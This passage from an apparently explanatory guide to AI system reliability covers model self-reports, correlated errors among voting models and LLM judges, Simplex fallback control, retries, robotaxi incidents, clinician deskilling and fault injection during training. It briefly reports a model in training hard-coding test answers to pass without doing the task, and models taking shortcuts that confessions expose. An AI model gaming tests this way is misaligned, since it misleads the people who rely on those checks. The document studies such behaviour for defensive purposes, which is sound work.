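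Almost all the cases that confessions missed involved real confusion, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This is their most important limit for error detection. Confessions are therefore best at exposing shortcuts, and much weaker at catching the consistent, unnoticed errors that repeated sampling also misses.

Training the same weights to answer questions and to report faults in those answers might also change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using a small set of extra weights to report these faults honestly and keeping them switched off while the main model answers.

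Retraining a model can also make it report fewer of its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already reported many of its failures. They trained it 20 times on puzzles that require a sum using four given numbers, and rewarded only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles and reported between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures.

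Rounding alone could cause large differences in how often a model reported failures. Feng and colleagues changed only how the program split each batch of examples into smaller pieces, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of splitting, the reporting rate ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. When they repeated a run with the same settings, the results matched bit for bit. Larger models also varied in how often they reported failures, but their success at the task varied more too, so the contrast between reporting and success was less clear.

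The researchers made the model's self-reports much more consistent by penalising it for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. This lowered accuracy somewhat in the small models and raised it slightly in a larger one. A team that relies on self-reports should measure them again after every retraining, since they can change even when accuracy stays the same.

### Voting and shared mistakes

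The next option is to ask several models. Suppose three models each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, independently, and the system takes the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. The vote is wrong if at least two models are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that half of each model's error rate comes from a shared cause, such as a popular misconception in everyone's training data. The shared cause makes all three wrong on 5 per cent of questions. On the rest, each model must be wrong 5.26 per cent of the time to keep its total at 10. The vote is then wrong on

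0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 0.058,

or 5.8 per cent of questions.

| Models voting | Wrong votes, independent errors | Wrong votes, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

However many models vote, the error rate in the last column can't fall below 5 per cent.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran each version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly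 tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The same faults appeared at both universities, so having different teachers and colleagues had not prevented them.

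Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, which used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. The two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. For systems where lives are at stake, Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can establish independence at the very low failure rates required. The question matters again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, they share a source of errors.

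Different language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

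Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the models' errors also appear to have shared causes. Agreement was higher among models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's best models are worse at checking one another than their separate origins would lead us to expect.

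A second model often judges the first one's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The researchers recommend testing every pairing of model and judge on questions with known answers. A team should choose the judge that catches the most of the first model's errors, even if another judge is more accurate overall.

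A system can also use disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. If a system referred a question to a person whenever the three models above disagreed, only the errors that all three share would remain. These would affect 0.1 per cent of questions if errors were independent, but 5 per cent if half the errors were shared.

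### Tests outside the model

For some tasks, ordinary software can check the answer without relying on a model's judgement. A program can confirm that a proposed route connects two points, or run a piece of code and compare its output with known results. In OpenAI's letter experiment, a few lines of code could have counted the words correctly, even when a sentence was followed by "(12)". Such a test catches an error even if the model makes it consistently and other models agree with it.

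Setting up these tests can take more work than any other check, since someone has to specify what a correct result looks like. The tests can also be slow to run, and untrusted code needs an isolated machine. Tests can also leave cases out. Barak and colleagues describe how a model in training may write a function that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. For example, a function that should sort any list could instead store the sorted versions of the lists in the test. Keeping some tests hidden from the model, or generating new random inputs for each run, makes this much harder.

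Software can't fully check many answers. It can confirm that a cited document exists and contains a quoted sentence, but not that the document is right or supports a broader conclusion. Search gives a model outside evidence, though Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. For a medical summary, software might therefore compare every dose with the patient's record and flag claims that vary when the model is sampled repeatedly, while a doctor reads the claims that neither check can settle.

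## Falling back after an alarm

Engineers planning what a system should do after an alarm start with how long it has before harm occurs and whether anyone could undo the action it was about to take. A medical summary can wait while a doctor checks a doubtful claim, but a car closing on an obstacle needs a response that takes effect within a fraction of a second.

### Choosing a response

Retrying takes the least effort. It often clears a transient fault but not a permanent one, and it leaves less time for another response.

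Reusing the last good value keeps a service running, as it could have done with Cloudflare's feature file. This suits values that change slowly, and the stored value needs an expiry time. If a car travelling at 20 m/s reuses a camera image for half a second, it moves 10 metres in that time without seeing any changes in the scene.

A simpler fallback system, such as a radar-based brake or a few fixed rules, will usually perform worse than a neural network. But engineers can test it far more thoroughly, and it is less likely to share the network's fault. Someone has to maintain it even though it rarely runs.

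Limits on speed or permissions leave the main system in control but reduce the harm it can do. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. A suspect agent could keep reading files but lose permission to delete them or send money. Limits work well with monitors that raise many false alarms, because each false alarm only makes the system somewhat slower or less convenient.

Abstaining makes sense when giving no answer does little harm, as with the mammogram reader. Handing a task to a person partway through is harder, because that person needs enough time, attention and skill to take over.

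Rolling back returns a system to an earlier saved state, as when a training run restarts from a checkpoint. A rollback can restore a file but can't recall a sent email. Stopping is simple to specify and prevents further wrong actions, but only once the order takes effect. In September 2026, OpenAI did not stop a research run by hand until about 2.5 hours after an alarm, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The company has since added a central system that halts a job within 35 seconds of the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes this system among its protections.

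The table suggests where to start.

| Time before harm | The action can be undone | The action can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Use the last good value briefly, then a simpler system | Switch to a simpler system that is already running, or stop if stopping is safe |
| Seconds to minutes | Retry, then abstain or limit permissions | Hold the action back, reduce speed or permissions, and ask a person while the system waits in a safe state |
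| Hours or more | Carry on under limits, and roll back if a slower check confirms the fault | Wait for an independent check or a person's approval |

If a monitor flags an agent's edit to a document, the agent can carry on, because someone can restore the old version later. If the monitor flags a bank transfer, the agent should hold it back, even if that delays a legitimate payment.

Most systems need several responses in a fixed order, and the delays add up. For example, three attempts that each wait 10 seconds for a reply delay the next response by 30 seconds. The response should also fit the reliability of the alarm. A monitor that raises a hundred false alarms for every real one could reasonably trigger a second check, but not a shutdown.

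### The Simplex architecture

Switching to a simpler system helps only if the switch comes early enough. The Simplex architecture is a standard way to ensure this. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. The architecture has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. A safety controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. A decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the motors.

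In each control cycle:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out what state the machine could be in by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. If the safety controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the safety controller takes over.
5. When the conditions for returning to normal are met, the decision module gives control back.

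*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller can keep every later state within the limits. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a shelf 10 centimetres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the robot can't stop in time. The decision module therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable states, well before the machine breaks a limit.

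Nobody can fully verify a neural network, which is a problem for most checks on these networks but not for this design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the design aims to limit the learned controller's authority. The network can propose any command, and the proof of safety still holds as long as the safety controller and the decision module work correctly.

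### Working out when to switch

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving straight towards a shelf. Its safety controller brakes at *b* = 1 m/s², and its high-performance controller can accelerate at up to *a* = 1 m/s². The decision module checks the robot every *T* seconds. At speed *v*, the robot needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, which is 2 metres at 2 m/s.

Switching at exactly 2 metres would be too late, because the robot keeps moving between checks. In the worst case it accelerates for the whole interval, covers *vT* + ½*aT*² metres and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. The decision module should therefore let the high-performance controller continue only if the distance to the shelf is at least

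*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

With a check every 0.1 seconds and a speed of 2 m/s, this comes to 0.2 + 0.005 + 2.205 = 2.41 metres.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Switch point, check every 0.1 s | Switch point, check every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.24 m | 0.88 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.71 m | 1.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.00 m | 2.41 m | 4.25 m |

A robot needs more space when its checks run less often. At 2 m/s, checking every half second instead of every tenth of a second makes the safety controller take over nearly 2 metres earlier, so the robot could not drive at full speed in a narrow aisle.

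The calculation also relies on the brakes working as expected. If a wet floor halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², a robot that starts braking 2.41 metres away hits the shelf at about 1.3 m/s. Engineers should calculate with the weakest braking they expect in service, or lower the braking figure when a sensor detects a slippery floor.

A wrong distance is just as dangerous, because if the robot's camera misses the shelf, the decision module may classify the situation as safe until the collision. A second copy of the same vision network would probably miss the shelf too, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors. The paper applies the architecture to perception, where learned and safety components cooperate. The decision module could get the distance from a laser scanner while the high-performance controller uses the camera.

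*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can disable them along with the controller they guard against. In a machine that can safely stop, running both on a separate computer avoids this, provided the brakes engage if that computer's signal stops.

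Verifying the safety controller is practical when its job is simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose safety controller prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by performing a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. A robot or aircraft moving through a crowd of others may need a safety controller too complex to verify in advance. For such cases, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with checks made while the system runs. They prove that the architecture is safe even if both controllers are unverified. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This approach needs more computation in each cycle, and the proof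 still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

### Returning to normal

The rule for switching to the safety controller works poorly for switching back. Suppose the robot is 2.40 metres from the shelf and moving at 2 m/s, just inside the 2.41-metre limit, so the safety controller starts to brake. A tenth of a second later the robot is 2.205 metres away and moving at 1.9 m/s. At that speed the limit is 2.195 metres, so under the same rule the high-performance controller would regain control immediately. If it then accelerated, the safety controller would have to take over again at the next check.

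Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. It can wear out machinery and make motion jerky. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) counts it among the drawbacks of safety filters, a rival method that adjusts unsafe commands instead of switching controllers, but a careless return rule can cause it in a Simplex design too. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the decision module switch back only if the system is both safe and stable. In practice, that can mean four conditions:

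- The machine has a wider safety margin than the one that triggered the switch, for example an extra metre.
- It has kept that margin for a minimum time, such as two seconds.
- The high-performance controller, which has gone on proposing commands without control of the motors, is giving sensible ones again.
- The system has not switched too often. After a third switch in an hour, say, it stays in the simpler mode until someone has inspected it.

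If the return rule requires an extra metre of margin, a robot that brakes to a halt 0.4 metres from the shelf stays there, because it is too close for the high-performance controller to resume. The design therefore also needs a slow, verified way to back out. Without one, the rule prevents chattering but leaves the robot blocking the aisle until someone moves it.

### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

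Designers of software services and agents must also decide when the system should stop relying on a component and when it should trust it again. For example, if an agent asks a payment service to refund a customer £40 and gets no reply, a timeout makes the agent's software treat the call as failed after a set period, perhaps 10 seconds. Without a timeout, one service that never replies can hold up the agent indefinitely.

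After an alarm, the software can retry the failed request. If the service is overloaded, immediate retries add to the load, so engineers lengthen the delay each time, for example to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. They also add a small random amount to each delay so that thousands of clients that failed together don't all retry at once. A request that failed because of a wrong password or a missing field will fail again, so the software should not retry it.

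Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If an agent, a library it uses and a gateway each try up to four times, one request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a service that is already failing. It is usually best to let only one layer retry, within an overall time limit.

The refund has a more serious problem, because a timeout doesn't show whether the service acted. It may have paid the customer before its reply got lost, in which case a retry pays the customer twice. An idempotency key prevents this. The key is a unique identifier that the agent's software creates for the refund and sends with every attempt. The service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again.

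This works only if the service records the key and the payment in a single database operation, because a crash between the two would leave a payment with no record of its key. The service should also reject a key that arrives with a different amount. Every attempt at the same refund has to use the same key. A language model that rewrites its request after a timeout may generate a new one, so ordinary software around the model should create the key and save it before the first attempt.

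A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Suppose a company's agents make 50 calls a second to a search tool, with a 10-second timeout. If the tool hangs, about 500 calls are waiting at any moment, which may exhaust the agents' own server. A circuit breaker counts recent failures and "opens" when, for example, half of the last 20 calls have failed. While it is open, every call fails immediately and the agents go straight to their fallback, such as a stored result. After 30 seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker waits another 30 seconds before trying again. Requiring several successful trial calls before closing makes the breaker less likely to switch repeatedly between open and closed.

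All of these patterns work only if the software can recognise the failure. When a tool promptly returns last month's price, the call doesn't time out, and the breaker can open only if a separate check rejects the price and counts it as a failure. Engineers can inject both kinds of failure to see how an agent handles them.

### A stop that went wrong: Cruise, October 2023

When a driverless car stops as a last resort, the industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

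On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Koopman reconstructed the next nine seconds from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Time after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
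| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Without the degraded mode, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The emergency stop worked, and the pull-over was a safety feature triggered by a wrong diagnosis. The perception system that made the diagnosis had just lost track of the pedestrian, partly because the car's body blocked the laser sensors' view of the area beside and beneath it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them. The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have found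 out what had happened before driving on.

Pulling over is a new action with its own hazards, so it needs its own check. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and argues that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to pull over quickly because the public had criticized its taxis for blocking streets. If so, a fallback meant to reduce the frequent but minor problem of blocked streets made a rare, severe accident worse.

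California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November. The fallback was only part of the reason for the suspension. Cruise acknowledges in its summary of the investigation that its staff played, or tried to play, the full video to officials without telling them about the dragging. Koopman thinks this lack of openness did more than the crash to end the company's operations.

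### Many cars waiting at once: Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the outage, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order.

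Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises demand to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take an hour to reach the front.

Waiting for remote confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car at one broken signal. The power cut made many cars fall back at once for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure of the fallback itself. A team that sizes its remote staff by the average number of requests will not be prepared for such a surge. The cars need a further fallback for when no answer comes, such as crossing slowly under four-way-stop rules or leaving the junction to park.

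Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. In January 2026, Waymo began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, when blocked streets could do far more harm.

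### No alarm at all: Waymo, November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

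A car's ability to stop doesn't help if nothing triggers it. *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (Geo News, 2026) reports a dozen or more incidents from April 2026 in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closures and drove past the signs. There was no alarm inside the car, so the company and the regulator had to provide the fallback by limiting where the cars could drive.

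Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once, in May, before recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June and updating their software. But AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on the company's filings, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. Still, the cars had returned to freeways before the fix was good enough, much as the warehouse robot switched back to its high-performance controller too soon.

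The regulator has set a stricter condition this time. Waymo's cars are banned from freeways until the company provides evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy, so staying off freeways was a temporary measure.

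A second recall, filed on the same day, concerns what a system should retain when its view is blocked. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car should have kept the last good value, which was the order to stop. An old camera image becomes dangerous within a second, but an order to stop should stay in force until the officer gives a new signal. Waymo completed a software update for this problem in early November.

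### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out. Cruise's remote staff had connected within five seconds, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 metres in that time. They were also too late to help the pedestrian, because Cruise's car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote help is therefore useful only if the machine can stay in a safe state while it waits. A designer should include the person's response time in the fault reaction time and measure it under realistic conditions, with staff who are busy with something else.

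Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact, because the driver would already have been watching the road. But people can pay less attention, or lose practice, when a system usually does the work.

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. After that, the centres used the system on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after.

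The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI system was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it.

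Other changes could explain some or all of the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors, and doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. In the study, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is lower than the rate without AI in the first period. This could mean that AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or that adenomas were harder to find in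 the second period for some other reason.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

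| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. But a moderate loss is still possible. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

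Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' rate fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect may disappear once AI is permanently removed. If they are right, the Polish result is more relevant to fallback, because a doctor who takes over when an alarm switches off a hospital's AI was probably using it the day before. However, of the two studies, the Polish one provides weaker evidence of cause and effect, and neither tested a system that failed in the middle of an examination.

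Until the answer is known, a hospital can schedule regular sessions without AI, as the Polish centres did, and track each doctor's detection rate in them. If the rate falls, the hospital will know that its fallback has weakened before having to rely on it.

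## Injecting hardware and data faults to measure what is caught

Engineers test how systems handle faults in chips and data by deliberately causing them, because real faults are too rare to wait for. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) use published error rates for memory chips to calculate that a program using a megabyte of memory for one second has about a 1 in 7.5 trillion chance of a random bit flip. Two flips in the same run are far less likely still, so experiments on random flips usually inject one fault per run.

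### One injection at a time

Suppose a team wants to measure how well a checksum protects the network that reads mammograms. It works through these steps:

1. State the fault model: which faults, where they strike, how often and for how long. Here it might be one flipped bit in one activation, for a single calculation, with the layer, image and bit chosen at random.
2. Record a clean run, which testers call a golden run. Fix the random seeds and the order of operations, as for an exact replay.
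3. Start again from the same state, inject one fault and let the program finish.
4. Compare the result with the clean run and classify the outcome.
5. Reset everything and repeat with a new fault.

An invented campaign of 1,000 injections might end like this.

| Outcome | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output matches the clean run | 700 |
| Detected | The checksum raises an alarm | 180 |
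| Crash | The program stops with an error | 60 |
| Hang | The program exceeds a time limit | 20 |
| Silent error | The program finishes normally with a wrong output and no alarm | 40 |

Of the 1,000 faults, 300 had an effect. The checksum caught 180 of those, so its coverage is 60 per cent. An operator would also notice a crash or hang, so 260 of the 300 faults (87 per cent) gave some warning. The other 40 would have reached a doctor. The "detected" row should include only faults that would have changed the output, because an alarm on a masked fault is closer to a false alarm than to a catch. The team can confirm this by repeating the detected runs with the alarm ignored.

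The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a wrong output. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, count a fault only if it changes the class that an image classifier chooses. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, count any difference in the program's output memory. A fault that moves the estimated chance of cancer from 70 to 69.9 per cent is harmless under the first rule but a silent error under the second.

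The fault injector also needs to be tested, because if it fails to change anything, every fault will appear to have been masked. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a tool that flips bits in the running totals of a GPU's matrix units. Its builders confirmed on the target chip that the tool changed those totals before they started any campaign.

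### From circuits to camera images

Testers can inject a fault at any level between a single wire and a camera image.

| Level | Tool | What it changes | Realism | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | gpuFI-4 for registers and caches, or a commercial simulator for single wires | A bit or wire in a simulated chip | High, if the simulated design matches the real one | Slowest, and needs a model of the chip |
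| Instructions | NVBitFI | The result of one instruction on a real GPU | Medium, because the tool can't reach hidden parts such as caches | Much faster, but needs the GPU |
| Tensors | PyTorchFI | A weight or activation in the network | Lower, because nothing represents the chip | Fast, and possible before the chip exists |
| Input data | AV-SensorFault-Toolkit | Camera images, laser scans or radar scans | Depends on how well the change imitates a real sensor fault | Cheap, and needs only recorded data |

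A particle beam, like the one Memon and colleagues aimed at a circuit board, produces physical faults. But beam time is expensive, and testers can't choose which bit to hit or repeat a fault.

Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, injected transient bit flips into 11 general-purpose GPU programs at two levels, using gpuFI-4 for simulated hardware and NVBitFI for instructions. The hardware-level tests took 1,258 machine-days and the instruction-level tests took 10. But for 23 of the 55 possible pairs of programs, the two tools gave opposite results about which program was more vulnerable. One program produced silent errors in 74 per cent of instruction-level injections but in very few hardware-level ones. A team relying on the faster tool would have protected that program first, ahead of others that needed protection more.

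The tools disagree partly because NVBitFI corrupts only values the program is using, whereas a particle can also hit a memory cell that won't be read again. The faster tool can also miss real damage. When Yang and colleagues had each program do its work three times and take a majority vote, the silent errors disappeared under instruction-level injection, but some remained in the simulated hardware. For example, a bit could flip in a finished result stored in a cache, too late for the vote to correct it.

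Yang and colleagues treat the hardware-level results as ground truth, but gpuFI-4 covers only faults in registers, shared memory and caches, not defects in the arithmetic or control circuits.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It represents 0.75 as 1.5 × 2<sup>−1</sup>. The exponent field holds the exponent plus 127, so here it holds 126, or 01111110 in binary.

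| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | 0.754 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 1000000 | 4.1 × 10<sup>−20</sup> |

Flipping the mantissa bit changes the number by about 0.5 per cent, which most networks would tolerate. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the number by 2<sup>128</sup>. Flipping the next-highest exponent bit from 1 to 0 reduces the number to almost zero.

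The effect therefore depends on the number as well as the position of the bit. In 3.0, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it gives a number close to zero instead of a huge one. Bires and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small image classifier that used 32-bit numbers. Flipping a given exponent bit hardly affected accuracy for some ranges of activations and reduced it sharply for others.

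### Flipping bits during language-model training

Altenbernd and two co-authors tested how such flips affect training. Their tool changes an input to a matrix-multiply instruction just before the GPU executes it, then restores the input right after. The wrong value therefore spreads through the calculation as it would on a faulty chip, but doesn't stay in the register. They trained LLaMA-architecture models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU.

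In the first test on the smallest model, with faults in about one in ten steps, only flips in the five highest exponent bits noticeably affected the loss. Flips in the top three produced NaN. Flips in the sign and mantissa made no visible difference. In a second test, which injected faults into more instructions, the weights drifted from those of a clean run in every case.

Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. The size of the gradient, normally about 2, rose in some runs to between 100 and 10<sup>19</sup>. Training programs limit such spikes by clipping the gradient. If its size *G* exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies the whole gradient by τ/*G*. With a limit of 1, for example, it divides a gradient of size 1,000 by 1,000.

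Clipping prevented most of the severe damage, but if a fault makes *G* infinite, τ/*G* is zero and the program discards that step's entire gradient. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its record of earlier gradients. When thousands of GPUs average their gradients, one faulty chip could waste a step for all of them, although the experimenters did not test this.

Their detector watches how much the weights change. At each step *t* it computes the typical size of the update in every group of weights and takes the largest, *R*<sub>t</sub>. It raises an alarm if

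|*R*<sub>t</sub> − *R*<sub>t−1</sub>| > μ / (α√Δ*G*<sub>t</sub>),

where μ is the average change in *R* early in training, Δ*G*<sub>t</sub> is the rise in the gradient's size since the last step, and α sets the sensitivity. The experimenters chose α = 0.05. If the gradient's size rises by 4, the alarm requires a change in *R* of ten times the early average. If it rises by 100, twice the average is enough. A gradient that is infinite or NaN always triggers the alarm. After an alarm, the program computes the latest step again.

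In the main test, the experimenters trained for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps.

| Parameters | Final loss, no faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without protection, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1 per cent or less and raised no false alarms in the clean runs.

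The experimenters used faults that suited the detector, injecting them into the two most sensitive matrix multiplications and into two exponent bits that do a lot of damage without usually producing NaN. They also switched the fault off during recomputation, as in TrainSDC, so the test did not cover chips that repeat the same error. The fault rate was far above anything in a data centre. The test therefore gives good evidence that repeating one step repairs large, transient errors, but little evidence about small or persistent ones.

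### What a defective circuit does to the output

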